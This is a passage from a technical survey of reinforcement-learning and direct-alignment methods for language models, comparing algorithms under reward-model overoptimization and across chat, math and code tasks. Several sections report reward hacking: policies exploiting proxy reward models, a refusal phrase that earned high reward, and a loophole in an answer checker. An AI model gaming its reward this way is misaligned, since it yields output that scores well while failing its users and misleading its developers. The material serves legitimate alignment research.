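Tracking real quality throughout training would take a huge number of human labels, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of them. Finally, they optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against a proxy's score and used the gold model to track the true reward.

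They optimized with PPO, without a KL penalty, and also with best-of-n sampling, which requires no training. This method samples n responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The selected responses' distribution has a KL divergence from the original policy of ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

With both methods the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold curves fit

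- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. Roughly, α measures how much the policy gains at first and β how quickly the proxy's errors catch up. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely beat chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, so the bigger policy did not exploit the proxy sooner.

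*UMM-RM* (2025) found the same early rise and later collapse with PPO and a newer reward model. The far end of such a curve can look like the broken but highly rewarded summaries in Google's benchmark. But a gold reward model is only a substitute for human judgment. Gao and colleagues note that reward models tend to be correlated, so a proxy may agree with a gold model more than it would with humans.

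### When training stops

To see how this can reverse a ranking, let α = 1 and β = 0.5, values chosen only for illustration. The true reward is then d(1 − 0.5 ln d). It peaks at 1.36 when d ≈ 2.7, where the KL is 7.4, and returns to zero at d ≈ 7.4.

Suppose a fast algorithm moves the policy three times as far per step as a slow one. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grows at a roughly constant rate.

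| Steps | d, slow | True reward, slow | d, fast | True reward, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 1.8 | 1.27 |
| 45 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 2.7 | 1.36 |
| 71 | 1.4 | 1.17 | 4.3 | 1.17 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 1.31 | 6.0 | 0.62 |
| 136 | 2.7 | 1.36 | 8.2 | −0.41 |

The two algorithms differ only in speed, and both reach the same best model if training stops in time. But the faster one would clearly win in a study that stopped at step 45 and clearly lose in one that stopped at step 100.

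Studies of preference training should therefore compare algorithms at equal KL as well as at equal step counts. In this example, the two algorithms tie at every KL, so the gap at step 100 comes entirely from the stopping point.

Comparing algorithms at equal KL is not perfectly fair either. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare how much different algorithms have optimized. PPO used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, and a policy's KL can also grow through changes unrelated to the reward. When they plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though PPO reached a higher peak gold score. The fairest comparison would show each algorithm's whole curve, including its peak under a reward it did not train on.

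The KL penalty further complicates such comparisons. In Gao and colleagues' runs, it worked like early stopping. The policy settled at a smaller KL, but its gold score at any given KL was no better than without the penalty. They caution that this may depend on the settings. If it holds generally, a study that uses different penalties for two algorithms is in effect stopping them at different points.

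Developers already account for overoptimization when deciding how long to train or which checkpoint to use. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used the checkpoint from step 150 for its AlpacaEval comparison because later checkpoints had higher rewards but lower win rates. DeepSeek limited R1's training on preference rewards for the same reason.

Comparing two methods at equal KL is most informative when they share a loss. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* compares IPO trained online with IPO trained offline, using a separate preference model as the gold standard for win rates. Both versions overoptimized. Online training usually had the higher win rate at the same KL, and it had the higher peak on all four datasets (summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and chat). Its lead was larger on summarization and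 helpfulness than on the other two. The offline results came from a sweep over many settings, while the online results used one fixed setting, so extra tuning can't explain the online lead. The stopping point can't explain it either, because online training usually won at the same KL too.

### How far the preference data can take a policy

The amount of preference data also limits how far a policy can usefully move. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit for an idealized case in which the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy with KL divergence K, guided by M comparisons, can gain at most

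σ √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The second term in the minimum comes from the number of relevant responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the best of N normal draws lies at most about σ√(2 ln N) above the average. Here N is about 2pM, so once K exceeds ln(2pM), moving further can't raise the limit, though it can still expose more of the reward model's errors.

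To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues had a 70B reward model label up to 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on different amounts of this data and recorded the peak gold score under best-of-n. The peak grew with the square root of ln M, with an R² between 0.97 and 0.99 when the labels had no noise. For the smallest proxy, ln M itself fit almost as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. If the formula holds, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the attainable gain by only about 40%.

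They selected or reweighted responses from the original policy instead of training policies with reinforcement learning. Selection and reweighting use KL very efficiently, so their KL budgets may be too strict for PPO or GRPO.

### DPO and its relatives

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO can also be overoptimized, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the TL;DR summarization dataset, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, which has a hinge loss. They tried seven values of β for each loss and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with the dataset's own.

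With all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as KL increased. The formula for reinforcement learning fit these curves well, but a quadratic in d fit them about as well. When β was low, the best model often appeared only a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The 1B model overoptimized almost immediately, while the 6.9B model overoptimized much less.

IPO was the least prone to overoptimization, probably because of the shape of its loss. If x is β times the gap between the two log-ratios in the DPO formula, DPO minimizes −log σ(x), which keeps falling as x grows. IPO minimizes (x − 1)², which is lowest at x = 1, so it stops widening the gap there and narrows any larger gap. IPO's poor result on dialogue in Google's benchmark suggests that this protection depends on the settings.

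Training statistics did not show where the win rate peaked. Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relation between the win rate and either the loss or how accurately the policy ranked preference pairs.

The cause also differs from that in PPO. DPO's loss doesn't determine what happens to responses outside the dataset, as the earlier example with three responses showed. Rafailov and colleagues demonstrated this in a small simulated environment, where all three losses shifted probability onto sequences that weren't in the data. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) gives a similar explanation, that these methods regularize the policy poorly because they use only responses that the current policy didn't write.

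DPO can still outperform PPO when the reward model is easy to exploit. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that DPO beat PPO from the same Alpaca-7B starting model, and attributes the result to severe overoptimization by PPO. Xu and colleagues found that PPO beat DPO on chat. Both results could be correct if PPO was near its peak performance in Xu and colleagues' study and well past it in the other.

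### Accuracy is not enough

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs it ranks as people do. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) shows that an accurate reward model can still train a policy very slowly. The spread of its scores also matters, because a prompt barely changes the policy when its responses get nearly equal scores.

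They prove that the time needed to improve the true reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average variance of the scores for a prompt)^(−1/3).

Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. The bound concerns the policy at the start of training, before it has drifted.

To test this, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model using RLOO and a range of reward models. Another reward model, ArmoRM, provided the gold scores. They first put all the reward models on a common scale. The table shows some of these reward models. The starting policy wrote the "own responses", and the "dataset responses" come from UltraFeedback.

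| Reward model | Score variance | Accuracy, own responses | Accuracy, dataset responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on a mix of both | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on dataset responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model with compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed version of the gold model ranks every pair correctly, yet it improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the imperfect models raised the gold score faster than training on the gold model. With longer training, the gold score leveled off sooner under the imperfect models and could fall. Stopping training at a different point can therefore reverse a ranking of reward models, as it can a ranking of algorithms.

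Across six reward models, variance perfectly predicted the order in which the training reward rose during the first epoch. Its rank correlation with the gain in gold score was 0.71, compared with −0.54 for accuracy on dataset responses. With only six models, neither correlation is statistically significant, and the negative one is partly due to the compressed model, which the researchers built to be accurate but slow. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gold score better than either alone, with a rank correlation of 0.83. The more accurate models also usually reached a given gold score with less KL.

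The best reward model also depends on the policy, because score variance depends on which responses the policy generates. A reward model that distinguishes excellent answers from decent ones well may give almost constant scores to a weak policy that generates neither. Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama policies with four public reward models, and the reward model that led to the highest gold score varied by policy. RM-Gemma-2B scored lowest on RewardBench, but it had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in its own score. Those gains did not carry over to the gold score because RM-Gemma-2B was inaccurate.

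The spread of a reward model's scores could affect comparisons between RLOO and GRPO. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each prompt's scores, which cancels their scale, and RLOO does not. GRPO could therefore look like the better algorithm when the reward model's scores have a narrow spread, but might not when the spread is wide.

### Which algorithm exploits errors fastest

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared algorithms under a reward that was very easy to exploit. Models had to decide whether to answer or refuse questions about images, some of them risky. One exact refusal phrase earned a reward of 5, and every other response earned −1. A 235-billion-parameter model then judged how many of the trained policy's responses were reward hacking.

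With 2-billion-parameter policies, RLOO gained reward fastest, followed by DAPO and then GRPO, which also hacked the reward least. GRPO's hacking rate was between 48% and 53% across model sizes, compared with 67–68% for RLOO. DAPO's rate fell from 67.2% at 2 billion parameters to 45.5% at 8 billion, slightly below GRPO's, so the ranking depended on model size, as it did for some algorithms on math.

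Yao and colleagues credit GRPO's normalization with weakening extreme rewards. The arithmetic partly supports this. If one response in a group of eight contains the phrase, its advantage is 6 under RLOO but only 2.6 under GRPO. But DAPO normalizes rewards in the same way, and at 2 billion parameters it led to as much reward hacking as RLOO. RLOO may simply have moved the model further from its starting point along the same path as GRPO, which a comparison at equal KL could reveal.

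The result doesn't show that GRPO is safer on ordinary preference data, because real reward models rarely give such a large reward for a single phrase. Their errors are often small, and GRPO can magnify small errors.

### Minimizing regret

Limiting KL keeps a policy from moving too far in a bad direction but also limits useful changes. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) instead changes the reward to allow for errors it may contain. The paper assumes the true rewards for a prompt's responses differ from the reward model's scores by at most δ in total.

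Distributionally robust optimization (DRO), the standard way to handle such uncertainty, picks the policy with the best worst-case reward. Wang and colleagues' method, DRRO, instead picks the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is the gap between a policy's reward and that of the best policy under the same true rewards.

The table shows how often each approach would generate each of three responses that the reward model scores at 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2, with δ = 0.5.

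| Approach | Probabilities | Worst-case reward | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the scores | 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| DRO | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| DRRO | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 0.59 | 0.21 |

DRO splits probability evenly between the top two responses, regardless of which one the reward model scores higher. DRRO also splits probability between them, but gives more to the top response. Wang and colleagues prove that if the reward model ranks the responses correctly, DRRO's true reward is never lower than DRO's.

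No one can list every possible response to a real prompt, so the practical version adds a bonus to the rewards in GRPO. The bonus is largest for sampled responses that score well but the policy rarely generates. The "soft" form spreads the bonus over the group, while the "hard" form gives it all to one response. In the best version, the bonus also grows with the policy's KL, on the assumption that the reward model becomes less reliable as the policy drifts.

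The test used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct as the policy. The proxy reward model agreed with a larger gold reward model on 85.7% of response pairs. The table gives each method's peak gold score, averaged over five seeds, and the proxy score and KL at that peak.

| Method | Peak gold score | Proxy score | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRRO, soft bonus that grows with KL | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32 |
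| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
| DRRO, hard bonus | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29 |
| BSPO, which avoids unfamiliar responses | 0.96 | 2.83 | 42 |
| Average of five reward models | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33 |
| InfoRM, which penalizes unusual features | 0.87 | 2.90 | 45 |
| DRO | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33 |

GRPO peaked slightly higher than PPO, but the gap of 0.07 may be noise, since the table of peaks has no error bars. Picking a method by its proxy score would have been a mistake, because InfoRM had the highest proxy score and one of the lowest gold scores. BSPO, the method that *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* proposes as a remedy, did worse than plain PPO.

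The KL values are much higher than the formula of Aouad and colleagues suggests. By that formula, even a billion comparisons would justify a KL of only about 21. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning uses KL inefficiently, so a single KL limit is unlikely to suit every method.

DRRO's lead is promising but not yet well established. Wang and colleagues used the gold model to tune DRRO over many settings, but ran PPO and GRPO with standard settings. The hard version of DRRO did worse than GRPO, so the benefit depends on details of the bonus. The policy was also very small, and its responses could not exceed 128 tokens. A team without a gold model would also not know when the true reward had peaked.

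The experiments with other proxies are more informative about whether rankings transfer. With a proxy that agreed with the gold model on only 73.6% of pairs, the methods' gold curves separated more sharply. With one that agreed on 95.2%, the curves moved close together, including those of PPO and GRPO. So at least part of the difference between algorithms came from how they responded to reward errors, and the choice of algorithm mattered less when the reward model was more accurate.

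### Exploiting answer checkers

Policies trained with rule-based rewards also exploit errors in those rewards. On questions about charts, Yao and colleagues rewarded a model only for following the required format. Its reward rose to 4.7 times the starting value, while its accuracy rose to only 1.1 times. Rewards that also checked the answer produced more than four times as much accuracy per unit of reward.

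Overoptimization was less severe in larger models but did not disappear. In the experiments on risky images, rewarding only the structure of the output encouraged models to refuse. The share of responses that the judge classed as reward hacking fell from 42.6% with 2 billion parameters to 18.3% with 32 billion, but the judge still rated the largest model's responses worse than those from before reinforcement learning 54.9% of the time. When the reward also included keyword matches with a reference answer, reinforcement learning improved average quality at all four model sizes.

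Switching algorithms doesn't prevent this kind of exploitation. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), models learned to use a loophole in the reward with both RLOO and GRPO. The paper's detection score rises when a model needs less of its reasoning to earn the reward, and it jumped under both algorithms as the model found the loophole. Developers can often find such a flaw by running the checker on answers they know are wrong, and then fix the rule, but the errors of a learned reward model are harder to list in advance.

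## DPPO, QRPO and pairwise losses: methods tested on both kinds of task

In each of three recent studies that trained models on both kinds of task, the method or design that did better on math or code generally did as well or better on chat. If errors in reward models often reversed rankings, methods that win on math or code should regularly lose on chat. In two of the three studies, the researchers were testing a method they had invented.

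### DPPO

PPO and GRPO clip the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, typically at 0.8 and 1.2. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* argues that this rule is too strict for rare tokens and too loose for common ones. Raising a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 shifts less than 1% of the total probability, but the ratio is 100, far outside the range. A drop from 0.99 to 0.80 stays within the range, at a ratio of 0.81, even though it shifts 19% of the total.

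A better rule would limit how much the whole distribution over next tokens changes. Total variation measures this change as half the sum of the absolute changes in probability over all tokens. It also equals half the average of |ρ − 1| over tokens sampled from the old policy, where ρ is the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. PPO in effect estimates this average from a single token, and the estimate is erratic when the token is rare.

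Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO) estimates the change in the distribution instead. It blocks an update only if the estimate exceeds a threshold and the update would push the token further from its old probability. Tracking the whole vocabulary takes too much memory, so the simplest version groups all tokens except the sampled one together. Total variation is then the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. Another version uses the KL divergence between the same simplified distributions. Tracking the 20 most likely tokens separately brought no significant gain.

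The table shows how far a token's probability can move before each rule blocks further updates. The DPPO thresholds are the ones used in most of the large math runs.

| Token's old probability | PPO, ratio 0.8 to 1.2 | DPPO, total variation 0.2 | DPPO, KL 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001, rising | 0.00012 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 0.5, falling | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 0.99, falling | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

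At these thresholds, only the KL version is stricter than PPO on very likely tokens. The total-variation version would still allow a token's probability to fall from 0.99 to 0.80, which is the paper's example of a change PPO wrongly permits. Both versions beat GRPO on math, so most of the benefit probably comes from loosening the limits on unlikely tokens.

A separate experiment supports this. When the researchers removed GRPO's clipping only for tokens with a probability below 0.1, a 1.7-billion-parameter model learned math faster. Many of the tokens that clipping had blocked were numbers, math symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Since", which often matter in a solution. Training without any limit eventually collapsed, but blocking only the updates that cut a token's probability by more than 0.5 in a poorly scored response prevented this. Those updates were at most 0.5% of the total.

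#### Results on math

The main comparison of DPPO with GRPO covered five large runs, which trained Qwen3 models with 8 or 30 billion parameters on about 13,000 math problems. DPPO ended with higher scores than GRPO on the AIME competition problems in all five, and GRPO collapsed in one of them. The paper reports these results only as training curves, without exact margins.

Part of DPPO's lead may come from a mismatch in computed probabilities that matters less for chat models without a mixture-of-experts design. The program that generates responses and the program that trains on them compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights, which can trigger clipping even when the policy hasn't changed. Mixture-of-experts models, which activate only part of their network for each token, are especially prone to this mismatch, and four of the five runs used one. But DPPO also led in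 the fifth run, which used an ordinary model.

#### Results with reward models

Two results gave reason to expect a smaller benefit on chat. Clipping had mattered little in Ahmadian and colleagues' preference experiments. In one of the DPPO paper's preference runs, the 20 most likely tokens already accounted for 99.4% of the probability at the start, which left little for rare tokens.

DPPO nevertheless raised the learned reward faster and further than GRPO in two experiments, one with Gemma-2-9B on UltraFeedback prompts and one with Qwen3-4B on HH-RLHF. Both used the same 8B reward model. The paper reports only that model's scores for these runs, which don't show whether people would prefer the responses. HH-RLHF includes prompts meant to test harmlessness, but the researchers didn't measure it.

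The AlpacaEval result comes from a third run, which trained Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback. The researchers evaluated GRPO as well.

| Model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.4 | 69.4 | 3,147 |
| GRPO | 77.1 | 72.2 | 1,756 |
| DPPO | 80.9 | 79.9 | 2,003 |

DPPO's score of 80.9 was a record for AlpacaEval's community leaderboard, but GRPO achieved 82% of DPPO's improvement over the starting model. DPPO's lead of 3.9 points is just under two standard errors, given the test's 805 prompts. Its raw lead of 7.7 points is much clearer, but its answers were longer than GRPO's.

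Responses improved as the learned reward rose, but only up to a point, so the researchers took these scores at step 150. At that step, DPPO had a reward of 51.3 and GRPO had 36.7. By step 450, the rewards had risen to 70.3 and 45.2. The final rewards in the other two experiments could therefore also come from models that gave better responses earlier in training.

The choice of step 150 may also have favored DPPO. GRPO's reward at step 450 was still below DPPO's at step 150, so GRPO may have needed more training to reach its peak. A fairer test would compare each method's best checkpoint, chosen on separate prompts.

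### QRPO

DPO learns from pairs of responses so that the prompt-specific constant Z(x) cancels. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) shows how to calculate the constant, so that a policy can learn offline from one scored response at a time.

Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the original policy's responses. With β = 0.1, a response that scores one point higher counts about 22,000 times as much, so a few extremely rare responses dominate the average. If the rewards follow a standard normal distribution, a usable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples.

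QRPO avoids this by replacing each reward with its quantile q, the share of the original policy's responses to that prompt that score no higher. Whatever the reward model's scale, the quantiles of the original policy's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The constant is then the same for every prompt:

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β(exp(1/β) − 1).

The loss for a single response is

(q − β log Z − β log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)))².

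With β = 0.1, β log Z is about 0.77, so training makes responses above the 0.77 quantile more likely and those below it less likely. At the optimum, a response that beats 90% of the original policy's responses becomes 3.7 times as likely, and one that beats only half becomes about one-fifteenth as likely. If both responses in a pair are excellent, QRPO can raise the probability of both, whereas DPO only widens the gap between them and may lower both.

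Quantiles discard the size of the gaps between scores, much as GRPO's division by the standard deviation does, so QRPO could also magnify noise when responses are about equally good.

#### Chat and LeetCode

Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO with DPO, SimPO and REBEL, which fits the difference between two rewards rather than just their order. For chat, they trained an 8B Llama model and a 7B Mistral model on two datasets, Magpie-Air and UltraFeedback, with ArmoRM as the reward model. For code, they trained the Llama model on LeetCode problems and used the share of tests passed as the reward. The chat columns give length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates, and the last column gives the average share of tests passed.

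| Method | Llama, Magpie-Air | Llama, UltraFeedback | Mistral, Magpie-Air | Mistral, UltraFeedback | Llama, LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.1 | 18.1 | 27.6 | 27.2 | 20.9 |
| DPO | 47.7 | 39.4 | 42.1 | 38.8 | 30.2 |
| REBEL | 46.3 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 31.5 | 26.1 |
| SimPO | 49.2 | 47.0 | 44.0 | 38.8 | 22.3 |
| QRPO | 50.6 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 38.8 | 32.7 |

QRPO came first or tied for first in every column, but its leads over the runner-up were small. On chat they ranged from 0 to 2.8 points, while the difference between two win rates near 50% has a standard error of about 2.5 points. On LeetCode, QRPO led DPO by 2.5 points, with reported errors of 1.0 and 1.4.

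The chat results also provide little evidence about the value of absolute rewards. QRPO estimated quantiles from only one reference response per prompt on Magpie-Air and three on UltraFeedback. With one reference, a response's quantile was 1 if it scored at least as high as the reference and 0 otherwise, which amounts to a comparison between two responses.

Matrenok and colleagues report that QRPO showed less length bias than DPO and SimPO in Llama models trained on Magpie-Air. On UltraFeedback, however, QRPO's Llama model had a raw win rate of 65.6%, almost 16 points above its length-controlled rate. A gap in that direction usually means the model writes long answers.

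#### SimPO's fall on code

The other methods changed order between chat and code. With the Llama model, SimPO came second on both chat datasets and last on LeetCode. It beat DPO by 7.6 points on UltraFeedback, about three standard errors, and trailed DPO by 7.9 points on LeetCode. These results fit this report's definition of a reversal, and unlike the GSM8K scores of Meng and colleagues, they come from models trained separately for each task. On Magpie-Air, SimPO led DPO by only 1.5 points, so the reversal depends on the choice of chat dataset.

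Matrenok and colleagues point to SimPO's length normalization, which its inventors designed with chat in mind. Tuning is another possible cause. Each method had 225 trained models, 216 of them apparently for chat, which would leave nine for LeetCode. Nine combinations of learning rate and β may not have included a good one for SimPO, whose best β for code can be very different from its best β for chat.

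### Pairwise and pointwise losses

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, searched much more widely, tuning eight offline methods on both chat and math. SimPO did best with a β of 1 or 2 on their larger chat models and 20 on math. With those settings, it trailed DPO on math by only 1.3 points.

Their main question was whether a loss should compare the two responses in a pair or judge each one separately. Let s₊ be the score that the policy implies for the preferred response and s₋ the score for the rejected one. In DPO, for example, the score is log(π/π₀). A typical pairwise loss is

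−log σ(β(s₊ − s₋)),

and a typical pointwise loss is

−log σ(βs₊) − log σ(−βs₋).

The pairwise loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected scores, while the pointwise loss pushes the preferred score up and the rejected score down regardless of the gap. With β = 1, a preferred score of 3 and a rejected score of 2, the pairwise loss is 0.31 and the pointwise loss is 2.18. Lowering both scores by 2.5 leaves the pairwise loss at 0.31 but cuts the pointwise loss to 0.95, even though the policy is no better at distinguishing the two responses.

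DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise in this sense. The pointwise group was APO-Zero, NCA, ASFT and Cal-DPO, which adds pointwise terms to a DPO-like loss. ORPO and ASFT are especially useful to compare because both score a response by its log-odds and differ only in how the loss combines the scores of the two responses.

The table gives win rates for summaries, length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates for chat and average accuracy on six tests for math.

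| Task and model | Pairwise average | Pointwise average | ORPO | ASFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Llama 3B | 91.1 | 90.8 | 90.2 | 87.2 |
| Chat, Llama 3B | 11.0 | 10.5 | 10.7 | 10.6 |
| Chat, Llama 8B | 27.7 | 22.6 | 28.3 | 20.8 |
| Math, Qwen 7B | 29.7 | 28.8 | 29.7 | 29.0 |
| Math, Qwen 14B | 32.3 | 30.8 | 32.8 | 30.8 |

Pairwise losses did better than pointwise ones on both chat and math, and their lead grew with model size on both. With the 8B Llama model, all four pairwise methods beat all four pointwise methods on AlpacaEval, which would happen by chance once in 70 times if the groups were equal. The same split appeared on chat with a 7B Mistral model and on math with the 14B Qwen model. At 7B on math, SimPO, a pairwise method, scored below two pointwise methods, and Gorbatovski and colleagues describe the groups as comparable.

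Tuning is unlikely to explain the result at 8B. NCA, one of the losing methods, was tried with 36 combinations of settings, compared with 18 for DPO and seven for SimPO. When scores are averaged over each method's three best settings, every pairwise method also scores higher than every pointwise method.

On math, the pairwise version also beat the pointwise one with two other scoring formulas, at both model sizes. It led by only 0.2 and 0.3 points at 7B, but by 2.4 and 0.9 points at 14B.

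#### A design that transfers without a full ranking

Across the eight methods, the rank correlation between chat at 8B and math at 14B is 0.79, which is significant at the 5% level even though the two tasks used different model families. The correlation between chat at 8B and math at 7B is 0.52, which is not significant at that level.

The higher correlation comes almost entirely from the difference between the two groups. Among the four pairwise methods alone, the correlation is −0.2. DPO ranked last of the four on chat and first on math, both by small margins. A developer could use the math results to rule out pointwise losses for chat, but not to choose among DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO.

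#### Why pairwise losses might do better

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses use some of the model's capacity to remove differences in average score between prompts, which doesn't improve the ranking of responses. On very easy tasks the model has enough capacity to remove these differences and still rank responses well, and on very hard ones it can't do much of either, so the choice of loss should matter most at intermediate difficulty.

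In a small simulation, the gap appeared only in networks of intermediate size, and only when the data contained such differences between prompts. The explanation is harder to test on language models. The researchers treat the 3B summaries as too easy and 3B chat as too hard, but they have no measure of difficulty that would have predicted this in advance.

The advantage of pairwise losses over pointwise ones may apply only to data that consist of simple preferences. The pointwise losses that Gorbatovski and colleagues tested used only the label of which response was better. QRPO also scores each response separately, but it gives each one its own target and uses quantiles to put every prompt on the same scale before training begins. It matched or beat DPO and SimPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues also limit their conclusion to offline training on fixed pairs, so it may not hold for online DPO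 or GRPO.

### Researchers testing their own methods

Researchers usually tune a new method more carefully than the methods they compare it with, and this can affect results more than the differences between algorithms do. The original ASFT had no β to tune. When Gorbatovski and colleagues added one, its win rate rose by 43.4 points on summaries and by 8.3 points on AlpacaEval with the 8B model. The same change improved ORPO by 7.0 and 3.5 points. A comparison between a well-tuned new method and the original ASFT could therefore have shown a large lead that came mostly from ASFT's missing β.

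A method's lead also tends to change when other researchers test it. In the SimPO paper, SimPO beat DPO by 3.8 points on AlpacaEval with Llama-3-Base. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that it led by 0.8 points with Llama 3.1 8B and trailed by 0.9 with the 3B model, while Matrenok and colleagues found leads of 0 to 7.6 points.

On math, the DPPO researchers tried several thresholds for their method and several upper clipping limits for GRPO, and every DPPO setting beat GRPO. They report no similar search on chat, where they compared only DPPO and GRPO. In the QRPO study, Matrenok and colleagues gave all four methods the same number of runs and chose settings on separate validation data. But they compared QRPO only with other methods that can train offline, and left a comparison with GRPO to future work. Neither study therefore provides much evidence about how a wider set of algorithms would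 rank.

Careful tuning doesn't solve the problem of unpublished failures. A new method that is only as good as its baseline on math and chat will still beat it on both by luck about one time in four. If researchers publish only in those cases, every published study will show an advantage that transfers. A method with a real lead on math and none on chat would also appear to lead on chat half the time, and its inventors could leave out the chat results when it didn't.

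The finding on pairwise losses is less exposed to this problem. Gorbatovski and colleagues weren't promoting a new algorithm, and both groups contained methods that other researchers had invented. A result favoring pointwise losses, or showing no difference, would have been just as publishable.

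## Changing the reward while keeping the optimizer fixed

Comparisons of algorithms on math and chat usually change the prompts and the reward together. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) varies the two separately and uses PPO for every run. The study can therefore show how much the prompts and the reward matter when the optimizer stays the same, but it can't rank optimizers.

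Each main run trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts for 60 batches, with no KL penalty. The prompts were competition math problems, questions from many subjects with known answers ("Web"), or open-ended requests from UltraFeedback ("chat"). Some runs based the reward on a checker, which was a program for math and a small model that compared answers with the references for Web. Other runs used Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model with 8 billion parameters that never saw a reference answer. Chat prompts have no reference answers, so only the reward model could score the responses to them.

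The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates, and Qwen2-72B-Instruct judged both chat benchmarks.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | none | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Math | Checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Math | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web | Checker | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
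| Web | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Web and chat | Checker on Web, reward model on chat | 77.6 | 81.1 | 43.6 | 72.9 |
| Math and chat | Checker on math, reward model on chat | 81.0 | 81.7 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Math and chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

All eight trained models scored between 77.6 and 81.0 on MATH500, while their AlpacaEval scores ranged from 29.9 to 61.2. The MATH500 scores are too close to rank, since each has a standard error of about 1.8 points and two runs of the same configuration with different seeds differed by 2.0. The rank correlation between MATH500 and AlpacaEval is −0.02, so MATH500 scores alone would not have helped a developer pick the best chat model.

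### Separating prompts from reward

Replacing the checker with the reward model raised the AlpacaEval score by 4.4 points on math prompts and by 12.7 points on Web prompts. Yin and colleagues argue that the reward model can improve chat only when prompts allow answers to differ in more than the final result. A competition problem may leave little to reward beyond a correct solution.

With the reward model fixed, moving from math prompts to chat prompts added 26.9 points, so the prompts account for most of the 31.3-point difference between the first and last runs in the table. But in the comparison that starts from Web prompts with a checker, the reward contributed 12.7 points and the prompts 13.4. The size of the reward's effect therefore depends on the prompts.

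The relative size of the two gains also depends on the starting model. With Qwen3-8B-Base, the reward model added 3.5 points on math prompts and switching to chat prompts added another 24.5, much as with the 4B model. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the same two steps added 6.6 and 5.2 points.

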